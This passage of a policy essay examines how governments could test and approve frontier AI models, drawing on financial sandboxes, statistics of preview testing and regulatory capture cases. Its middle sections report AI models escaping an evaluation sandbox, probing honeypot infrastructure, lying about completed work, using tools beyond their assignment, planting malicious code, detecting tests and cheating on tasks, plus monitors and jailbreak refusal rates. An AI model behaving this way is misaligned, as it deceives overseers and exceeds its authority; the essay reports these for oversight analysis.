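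Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, puts more weight on the threat. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed. He also fears that a president could use unwritten rules to reward friends and punish opponents, especially as the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its military contracts. He concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

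The text of the order supports the White House's position, because the order created no licence. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary. There is evidence that fear was not OpenAI's only motive. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

Still, "voluntary" is a poor description of some of these events. Anthropic could not lawfully have offered Fable 5 to foreigners between 12 and 30 June, regardless of the order's wording on licences. Even developers that face no legal order have a reason not to refuse. The law firm Skadden told clients that companies outside the framework might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

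The critics are therefore right about June and early July, when Anthropic needed approval and OpenAI had good reason to want it. They are less clearly right about September, because nobody outside the process knows what officials asked of the developers of Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

A formal licence might be better for developers than the present arrangement, because it would normally come with published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. A firm that the FCA turns away from its sandbox can still apply for an ordinary licence. A developer that officials asked to hold back a model in 2026 had no such alternative. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started using the model.

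### What Congress has proposed

Anthropic says clear rules should be written into "strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these questions. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

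Other proposals would supply some of the missing public information. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company can work out how many operations it will use before training begins, which would answer the complaint that developers have to guess whether they are covered. But De Mooy warns that the threshold measures risk poorly, since a developer can stay just below it or make a model much more capable with a small amount of further training.

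The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. H.R. 6356, a civil rights bill, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. In July, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service asked whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require such tests by law. It also noted that the June order came without new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

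## What would end a test of a model

A supervised test can end because its time runs out, the product meets a measured standard, a stopping rule halts it, or a change in the law gives the product an ordinary legal status. Laka, the British bicycle insurer, ran to the end of its agreed period and then had to meet the same standard as any insurance agent. A stopping rule ended the trial of Pfizer's heart drug. Singapore's telemedicine clinics moved to a new kind of licence once Parliament had created one. A regulator can set an end date for a test of a general-purpose model as easily as for any other test, but reaching that date won't establish whether the model is fit for general release.

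### Deadlines and changes in the law

The effect of an end date depends on what happens if nobody has made a decision by then. If the model must come off the market, the developer has a strong reason to produce evidence early, but if the developer may release it, officials must hurry. The American review of 2026 favours the developer, because nothing in the June order stops a release once the 30 days are up. GPT-5.6 became generally available after a 13-day preview, and nobody published a result from it.

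South Korea has tried linking the end of a test to a change in the law. Its financial sandbox opened in 2019 and exempts a company from particular rules for up to two years, with one renewal of up to two more. A company could finish its fourth year with the old rule still in force, so parliament amended the Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, which governs the scheme. A company can now ask the government to change the rule, and if the government agrees, the company can keep trading while officials revise the law, for up to another year and a half, or five and a half years in total.

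The extension keeps customers from losing a service because a ministry was slow. But it also lets a permit outlast its original term because officials plan to change the law, with no new evidence about the product. A model developer would gain little from it. Its model would be obsolete long before the five and a half years ended, and there would usually be no rule to change, since few countries require a licence to release a model.

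Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would create such a requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his view that governments should have frontier models tested and audited, as they do cars, aircraft and drugs, and that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". The requirement would give a test a goal, but lawmakers would still have to decide how safe a model must be and how to determine whether it is that safe.

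### What a clean record proves

A preview with 20 corporate customers, each with 100 employees who use the model 25 times apiece, produces 50,000 sessions. If none leads to a serious incident, the developer will want to call the test a success.

Even 50,000 sessions without a serious incident would leave a 95% upper bound of about 6 in 100,000 on the rate of such incidents per session. If each session independently has a probability p of a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in N sessions is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/N.

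If a billion people then had one session each per week, a rate of 6 in 100,000 would mean 60,000 serious incidents a week. The true number might be zero, but the preview's results would be consistent with either. Lowering the bound to ten incidents a week would take 300 million sessions without a serious incident, or about 115 years of testing at 50,000 sessions a week.

Even this assumes that the sessions are independent, which they aren't. The same 2,000 people account for all of them, and whether something goes wrong may depend mostly on a person's job. In the worst case, the preview is only as informative as 2,000 independent trials, and the bound is 25 times higher, at 15 in 10,000.

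The calculation does not work for deliberate misuse, because it assumes that the people in the preview resemble the public. If one person in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious attack, a billion users would include 10,000 attackers, while a vetted preview would probably include none. Officials can therefore learn almost nothing from the customers' clean record about how well the filters would stop attackers.

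Officials and developers must also agree on what counts as serious. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as a model foreseeably causing more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A test can't wait for an incident that large, so smaller events that happen earlier have to count as serious.

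### What testing before release can add

Testers can imitate the attackers whom a vetted preview excludes and measure how often their attempts work. The number of successful attacks after release depends on that rate and on how many people try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%.

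At a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from the model. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for abuse. But it shows why a regulator should ask how the whole system performs under sustained attack, not only how the model answers a single request.

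Testers can also look for harm that no user intended. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and got into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test from the evaluation's hardest tasks and added tempting routes into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to use those routes in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The 3/N rule applies here too, so seeing no attempts in 300 runs would still allow a true rate of about 1%.

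The supply of test cases is less of a problem if a developer uses deployment simulation, which means replaying past conversations with the new model, letting it write its own replies, and counting how often it misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the company registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, such as lying about its use of tools, before checking them against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that where the real frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts.

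Replaying old conversations is better than waiting for a preview to go wrong. Three million replayed conversations without an incident would put the upper bound on the incident rate at about one in a million. Old conversations also look more natural than test questions, which models sometimes recognise as tests.

Agents are the hardest case, because what an agent does depends on files, accounts and network services that the developer has to simulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Old conversations also leave out people who will start using the new model only because it can do something the old one couldn't. A start-up releasing its first model has no past conversations to replay, so it would learn far more from a preview than OpenAI would.

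### Rules for stopping early

A clinical monitoring committee can halt a trial when deaths cross a limit set in advance. Officials could write a similar rule for a model's minor failures. If they would tolerate one incident in 10,000 sessions, that rate would produce about five in a preview of 50,000 sessions, and they might agree to halt the preview at ten. A model that fails at exactly the tolerable rate would have a 3% chance of triggering the rule, compared with 93% for a model that fails three times as often.

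Those odds apply only if officials learn of every incident. If logs and complaints reveal only half of them, the chance of stopping the worse model falls from 93% to 22%, so the preview would probably run to its end and look acceptable.

Utah's sandbox for legal services has tried to measure harm in a similar way. The state's Supreme Court opened it in 2020 to companies that ordinary rules would have kept out, such as law firms with owners who are not lawyers. Its Office of Legal Services Innovation watched for three kinds of harm to customers: getting a poor legal result, failing to use a legal right, and buying a service they did not need. Companies sent in data regularly, and the office published the number of complaints alongside the number of services.

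Complaints per service is a weak measure of harm. A tenant who loses a case after bad advice may blame the judge, and somebody who never learns of a right will not complain about missing it. Complaints about a model would miss even more, because the victim of a fraudulent email does not know which model wrote it, or whether a model did. The Utah court also set its experiment to end after a fixed time, first two years and then seven, though it had the complaint figures.

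For severe harm, a sensible rule would count near misses, as aviation regulators do. OpenAI monitors Astra with programs that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI says it wants future models to do what people intend so reliably that these safeguards never trigger. A supervisor could count the triggers, have someone rule out the false alarms, and halt the preview if the rest passed an agreed limit. That limit would have to be low for a model that can break into computers. The count would also give officials a measure to watch long before anyone was hurt.

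### Releases that developers called off

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that during internal tests the model tried to hide what it had or had not done, and that it used other companies' tools and went beyond its assignment without asking permission.

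Testers in a preview might well have missed the first fault, because they report what annoys them and may be satisfied when an agent falsely says it has finished the job. Researchers found the deception because they could compare the model's account with the record of its actions.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous abilities, requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a highly capable model, which isn't a number that outsiders can check. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI has also added an earlier check, requiring Astra to pass alignment tests before the company's own staff could use it, according to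 its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

Another tester can reach a different result. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on the model almost four weeks after it went on sale, on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) summarises them. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

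Both accounts can be accurate, because the two teams set different tasks. The model also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour in real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the result worrying because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real. The model would have passed an exit standard based on OpenAI's tests alone, but might have failed one that also required a clean result from the institute.

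Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding the newer model back but argues that no private company should make that decision. OpenAI had a strong incentive to release the model because its annual developer conference was the next day and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Rivals might not show the same restraint. The announcement may have brought OpenAI some publicity, but it was a costly way to get it because investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems at the time.

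Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

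Anthropic's pause has a condition for ending it, which is an improvement on most previews, which have only an end date or nothing. But Anthropic will judge its own filters, and it can change the condition if the pause becomes expensive. The pause covers only general release, so vetted organisations could still get a new model during it. If the filters take a year to improve, those organisations could use a model for a year that nobody else could buy, and the limited preview would have become an ordinary product for selected customers.

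### Cheating rates as a standard

A company would find it harder to reinterpret an outsider's test with a published score. One candidate is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan offered in early December 2026. It records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
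| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If a regulator kept models in preview while they cheated in more than a tenth of runs, two of these five would stay there, and few people would call that unreasonable. The two Google models' cheating rates are almost 55 percentage points apart, which is a good argument against vetting companies instead of products, as the FDA tried to do with medical software.

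A stricter limit would be much harder to defend. Gemini 4 Neon would fail at a 5% limit, and only OpenAI's model would pass at 1%, so a small change in the limit would decide which companies may sell their best products. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, testers would also need about 5,400 runs to be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. Running the same 25 scenarios 216 times each would reach that total but would not show how the model behaves in other scenarios.

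Cheating is also an imprecise measure of danger. An agent that quietly edits a test so its code passes and one that steals a password to finish faster have both cheated, but a regulator would care far more about the second. Developers could also train their models on the published scenarios, which would lower the score without necessarily making the models more honest. Gray Swan or a regulator could guard against that by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often.

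Replacing test tasks often is expensive, and it gets harder as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a report of November 2026, it put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Timing skilled people on 100 tasks of 27 hours each would take about 68 working weeks of labour.

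METR also found that the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Over a six-month test of the kind the FCA runs, the length of task the best models can handle would therefore about triple. A standard that was demanding when the test began could be too easy by the end. OpenAI met the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. The company suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a replacement from flaws disclosed more recently, though it has only 20 of them. A regulator can still use a perfect score on a test that has become too easy to judge that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not to judge how much more dangerous the next one is.

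A regulator could avoid relying on any one score by asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they probably cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. An official could reject a safety case because of a gap in its reasoning, even if every score in it looked good. To do so, the official would need to know the technology about as well as the developer does and give reasons that a court could follow.

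### When the model changes after the test

By the time a test of one model ends, its maker has often released another. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. It published safety tests for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. These four rounds of models came within eleven weeks, less than half the length of a typical FCA test.

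Approval would expire almost at once if it covered only the exact version that officials examined, and it would mean very little if it covered everything sold under the same name. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was an update to a model OpenAI had judged safe to release, but it was worse in the ways that mattered most. OpenAI says it will keep using the same underlying model for future GPT-6 versions while it works on the faults.

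OpenAI's practice is between the two. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and reports many of the same alignment tests that the company ran on Astra, including the honeypot test and checks on whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users. After an exit, a regulator could similarly require any developer to run a fixed set of tests on every new version, and require a new preview only if the results got worse or the model could do something new and dangerous. The MHRA is considering change control plans for medical software that work in much the same way.

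Retesting the model would not catch every change that matters. OpenAI launched Astra with deliberately cautious safeguards that it expected to interfere with some legitimate work, and planned to adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If a regulator had approved the model with its strict filters, those adjustments would make the product less restricted without changing the model's weights. An approval would need to cover the filters, the tools the model can use and who can use its riskier abilities, and require a new check when any of these changes substantially.

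With a hosted model, the developer could also keep the last approved version running and switch back if the new one failed. The developer cannot recall published weights, so tests before publication would have to cover what the model could do after retraining as well as what it does at release.

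## Evidence of regulatory capture

A standard for ending a sandbox test protects the public only if officials are willing to fail products that don't meet it. Officials who had come to serve the firms in the sandbox would look for reasons to pass those products. Critics often warn that sandboxes encourage such regulatory capture, but few specify what evidence would prove it.

Four kinds of evidence would count, though each has an innocent explanation that a critic would have to rule out.

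| Evidence | What it would look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules bent towards participants | A regulator keeps an exemption in place after a firm fails to meet the terms of its test | The test showed that the rule was a bad one |
| Rivals shut out | A regulator approves one firm and refuses others with the same product | The others were not ready, or never applied |
| Harms overlooked | Officials ignore complaints about a participant that they would investigate at another firm | The complaints were unfounded |
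| Staff moving to the firms | The official who approved a test soon joins the firm or its lawyers | Few people know the field, so they change jobs within it |

In Sarro's study of Canadian crypto platforms, regulators bent the rules by making the platforms' exemptions permanent when the platforms could not comply with ordinary law. The regulators may have done this mainly for the platforms' customers, who would have lost a service they used. A researcher would need internal papers or interviews to know the regulators' motive.

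Firms' gains from joining a sandbox, and their praise for it, are much weaker evidence of capture. British participants raised more money than similar firms, but they might also have done so if the FCA had simply chosen good firms and protected those firms' customers well.

### How a sandbox could favour its participants

Knight and Mitchell point out in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox must benefit firms or none will join, and that any benefit is also an advantage over competitors outside, which they call regulatory privilege. Suppose a regulator gives one company a limited licence to test a payment app. A competitor with a similar app must apply for a full licence, and by the time it gets one, the first company has customers and a known brand. The first company also gets free answers from the regulator about what the law requires, while its competitor pays a law firm for a less certain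 opinion.

A regulator's approval is worth more to a firm when fewer firms have it. Suppose customers who bring in £10 million of profit a year would move to whichever firms were approved. Five approved firms sharing them equally would make £2 million each, so one of them would gain £8 million a year if it could persuade the regulator to refuse the other four. Knight and Mitchell draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries use regulation to keep new competitors out.

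Knight and Mitchell warn that sandboxes could also make enforcement unequal. Officials may start to see firms that joined as honest and firms that stayed out as suspect, even if they had good reasons for staying out. Firms would then feel they had to join, and the regulator would in effect decide who could enter the market. When Knight and Mitchell wrote, sandboxes were too new to provide much data on whether this was happening.

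Officials also have a stake in a sandbox's success. Allen argues that they depend on participants for information and look bad if a firm they chose fails. Public Citizen adds that officials often cannot share what they learn, so other experts cannot correct them.

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, think the British sandbox engages in "riskwashing". By analogy with greenwashing, this means that a regulator makes a product seem less risky through checks that only superficially resemble a real effort to assess and reduce the risk. They give three reasons. A test on a few selected customers cannot reveal a product's effect on the whole financial system. Officials and firms talk in private, so outsiders may hear a selective account of the risks. And officials who helped to shape a product cannot judge it independently.

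Brown and Piroska are right about the limits of small tests, and the problem is worse for a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in ways no preview has covered. Their complaint about secrecy has some direct support, because the FCA's sandbox team refused to answer their detailed questions and referred them to its website. Their claim about independence is weaker. Case officers help design a test, but the FCA then applies its ordinary licensing standards when a firm asks it to lift the restrictions. Brown and Piroska relied on the FCA's publications and on work by journalists and advisory firms, and they did not identify a dangerous product that the sandbox had made look safe.

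Governments may also be lenient with firms because they are competing to attract them. Brown and Piroska quote the FCA's 2015 hope that Britain would "remain Europe's leading FinTech Hub". Ahern expects similar rivalry over AI within the EU, where a country that opens its sandbox early can hope to attract AI companies and help its own. If national authorities interpret the AI Act differently, companies could choose the sandbox with the interpretation that suits them, which she calls "sandbox arbitrage". For example, a start-up with an email assistant might look for officials who would not treat it as high-risk just because some users ask it to sort job applications.

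No authority can waive the Act, so countries would have to compete through generous interpretations and light checks, which outsiders would find harder to spot than a waiver. So far this is a prediction, because only Spain had a sandbox running when Ahern counted them.

### Payactiv and Upstart

The best-documented American case involves the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer lending law. In 2019 it set up a "compliance assistance sandbox" and revised its scheme for no-action letters, in which it promised not to enforce a law against a company. *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) counts ten letters and similar orders from the office that ran both schemes.

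In December 2020 the CFPB approved Payactiv, a Californian company that lets employees draw wages they have already earned before payday and takes the money back from their next pay cheque. If such an advance is credit, the Truth in Lending Act requires the provider to disclose its cost as a lender would. A $5 fee to receive $100 ten days early, for example, amounts to an annual rate of about 180%. The CFPB decided that Payactiv's product was not credit, because the company did not assess borrowers' credit risk or make its fees mandatory. The approval protected Payactiv from liability under the Act.

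Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports that 96 organisations and individuals wrote to the CFPB in October 2021, asking it to regulate wage advances like Payactiv's as credit. They criticised both the Payactiv approval and a broader opinion the CFPB issued in 2020.

The CFPB warned Payactiv on 3 June 2022 that it might end the approval, because the company had wrongly suggested in public that the agency endorsed its products. On 30 June the CFPB announced that it had rescinded Payactiv's "special regulatory treatment", but Payactiv had asked for this. The company had written on 21 June that it planned to change its fees, which would have required a modified approval, and it chose to give up the approval instead (CFPB, 2022). According to Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022), the order recorded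 that Payactiv wanted to make the changes "without CFPB review".

Officials threatened to withdraw the approval over the claims of endorsement, but never had to decide whether to do so. The warning may well have influenced Payactiv's request.

Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers for banks, left its arrangement in the same month for a similar reason. In 2017, under an earlier version of the scheme, the CFPB promised not to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, against the company's use of AI, and it renewed the promise in November 2020. Upstart later wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the CFPB did not have enough time to review them. According to Dodd Frank Update, Upstart asked to end the arrangement and described the decision as mutual.

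Both companies gave up supervision just as they were about to change their products, when officials had good reason to look at them again. A developer that updates its AI model every few weeks would face the same choice far more often.

The CFPB later criticised its own scheme. Its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) notes that the bureau approved no other company offering wage advances. It also says that Upstart came to lead its market after receiving the 2017 letter, although other companies had similar models, and that outsiders seem to have taken the letter as an endorsement. Upstart's shares began trading 16 days after the CFPB renewed the letter, and in 2021 the company arranged 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

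This does not show that the CFPB shut rivals out. Under the 2019 policy, as Knight and Mitchell describe it, a company whose product closely resembled an approved one could apply using public information about that product. The CFPB did not say whether any of Payactiv's competitors applied. The renewal also cannot explain why Upstart went public, since that takes months of preparation, although it may have reassured investors.

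There is better evidence that the scheme failed to prevent a harm. Nonprofits raised concerns about Upstart's model using applicants' education, including which university they had attended. Upstart agreed to appoint an independent monitor, who found that the model produced "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to test whether this broke the law, and the monitor ended the work. A disparity is not always illegal, because a lender may be able to justify using a factor that predicts repayment. The monitor's finding therefore does not prove that the CFPB ignored a violation, but it concerned the law that the agency had promised not to enforce.

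The CFPB also worried that former employees would use their contacts to win special treatment for particular companies, but it named no case of this happening.

Elections seem to have shaped the scheme more than its participants did. Under new leadership, the CFPB dropped its sandbox and no-action policies in September 2022. It issued stricter ones on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump returned to office, and withdrew them on 12 May. In late December 2025 it declared that wage advances meeting certain conditions are not credit, largely restoring its 2020 opinion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB Restores and Enhances 2020 Interpretation* (2026). Any company that meets the conditions can rely on the new opinion, so it gives Payactiv no privilege over its competitors, though it could still reflect the whole industry's influence.

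### Who saw the White House framework

In 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 for reviewing frontier models before release, and on 4 August it briefed selected companies. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds Google and quotes a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. These accounts can all be true if officials held more than one meeting that day, as Axios suggests.

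Smaller developers disagreed about how the framework would affect them. Nolan reports that some open-source laboratories feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all. Others thought that leaving open models out would help companies catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. According to Axios's sources, the text explicitly says it does not restrict open models after release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a more practical worry that companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

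Open-source developers had a powerful sympathiser in the meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia staff took part and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open-source AI, had met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. But Nvidia also sells chips to the largest laboratories, so its interests differ from those of small developers.

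On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories accept that officials may need to keep some details secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for documents about the framework and its legal basis.

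The invited companies have an advantage because they know what officials will look for and can build their safeguards to match, while other developers may spend months on the wrong problem. However, none of these reports includes an example of a smaller developer that the framework has kept off the market. The clearest sign of industry influence came before the June order, when the administration calmed the companies by cutting a planned 90-day review to 30 days. That may have been a concession to industry, but the White House was also worried about losing ground to other countries.

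Outsiders cannot read the framework, so they cannot tell whether it favours the companies that have read it. This secrecy makes it easier to suspect regulatory capture, but it also makes capture harder to prove.

### Who backs the SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz's bill, which would let AI companies seek waivers of federal rules, has support from industry and from groups that favour lighter regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* quotes Meta, the chip designer Arm, the computer maker Dell, and trade associations such as TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. Americans for Tax Reform hopes the bill will produce a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way" for Congress to repeal. The Abundance Institute likes the bill because "it flips the burden onto regulators".

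Some of the supporters are not large companies. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, praised the bill, as did Carnegie Mellon University and the Coalition for Health AI. Microsoft said only that it appreciated Cruz's leadership and looked forward to working with the committee on the bill. The committee's collection of statements includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

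A company's support for the bill is weak evidence of capture, because companies often support laws that would benefit them, and some of those laws also benefit the public. Meta praised the bill's broad scope, which it said could help many businesses and "not just a select few". A company that wanted a privilege for itself would have little reason to welcome a broad scope, though one that mainly wanted fewer rules for everyone might. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, welcomed Cruz's wider AI plan and later signed the letter asking the White House to publish its framework.

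If Congress passed the bill, researchers could gather better evidence by counting how many waivers went to large companies and how many to small ones. They could also check how often the White House overruled an agency, and for whom.

### Evidence against capture

Sandboxes reject many firms, but this is weak evidence against regulatory capture. The FCA accepted 14 of 142 applications in the year to March 2026. A low acceptance rate makes a place more valuable, and rejecting newcomers can benefit established firms. A regulator would have to reject powerful applicants to show independence, and few large firms apply to the FCA's sandbox.

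Some regulators have also acted against companies they knew well. The CFPB warned Payactiv, and Singapore's health ministry revoked a telemedicine clinic's licence several years after running its sandbox for the industry. The CFPB's warning is the weaker example because it came from new leaders who had not approved Payactiv themselves, and officials find it harder to admit their own mistakes than their predecessors'.

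The American previews of 2026 are difficult to explain as capture. The government's controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 only reluctantly. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of an "arbitrary and burdensome" system that amounted to licensing.

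These events suggest that the executive was gaining power over the companies, which is a different failure from capture. Making regulators more independent of industry helps prevent capture, but preventing executive overreach takes courts, written criteria and limits on what officials may demand. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work so that the public can see and question it.

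If officials can decide in secret, they can punish one company while favouring another, and a company that fears punishment has a strong reason to seek favour. The coalition that wrote to the White House raised both dangers in its letter.

There is little direct evidence of capture in any country. Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and says policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition. Even a careful study might not detect favouritism, because so few firms take part. The FCA has accepted about 200 in ten years. Suppose it took enforcement action against 2% of other firms over some period, but only 1% of sandbox firms. It would then act against about two of the 200 sandbox firms instead of four. Even if it treated all firms equally, it would act against two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time by chance.

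Researchers could learn more by following individual decisions. They could check whether officials applied the published criteria, how quickly they dealt with complaints, and where the officials worked five years later. Nobody appears to have done this for a large sandbox.

### Safeguards and signs that they work

The CFPB's January 2025 policy had unusually thorough safeguards. The agency said it would never approve just one company on a topic, and would invite the applicant's competitors to apply. It would publish each application and take comments for 60 days. Companies could not advertise an approval, and the approval would lapse automatically if they materially changed the product. The agency would also generally refuse applications from companies whose outside lawyers had once been CFPB attorneys.

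The Consumer Bankers Association's *Dead Fish Changes to CFPB Innovation Policies Disregard Fundamental Legal Ethics* objects to the rule on lawyers, calling it a lifetime ban, and says the CFPB should think more highly of its own staff. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) notes that the agency introduced the changes without public comment, even though the policy was meant to promote openness. The policy lasted 122 days, and the comment period on a single application would have taken about half that time, so it provides almost no evidence on whether the safeguards work.

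Knight and Mitchell would limit officials' discretion. They suggest admitting any firm that meets objective criteria, as Australia first did, or at least giving rejected firms written reasons and a chance to appeal. They think a test should last no longer than its regulatory question requires. They also want regulators to promptly publish what they learn, including the legal analysis, so that competitors get the same guidance. Brown and Piroska would give more bodies the power to block a decision. This would make capture harder, because a firm would have to win over several bodies, but it would also slow a process that is already slow for software.

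The CFPB had published its approval of Payactiv, so critics could attack the decision by name, and eight months later the agency warned the company about its claims. The critics' letter may not have caused the warning, because the CFPB's leaders had also changed by then. Opponents of the White House framework, however, cannot object to specific terms because they have not seen the text.

Expiry dates have worked poorly when regulators could extend an exemption, as they did for the Canadian crypto platforms. An expiry date limits a firm's influence only if the product comes off the market by default and keeping it there requires a public decision. Officials also need a plan for customers who depend on the product, or they will be reluctant to let its approval lapse.

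Outside evaluators have a better record. Upstart's monitor found disparities in a product that the CFPB had shielded from enforcement, and the UK's AI Security Institute found worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had called it the company's most aligned model. Neither evaluator could require a change. The monitor's dispute with Upstart also shows why an evaluator and a company should agree on the method before either knows the result. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays could also become dependent on it, so it would be better for a regulator to choose the evaluator and let it publish its findings.

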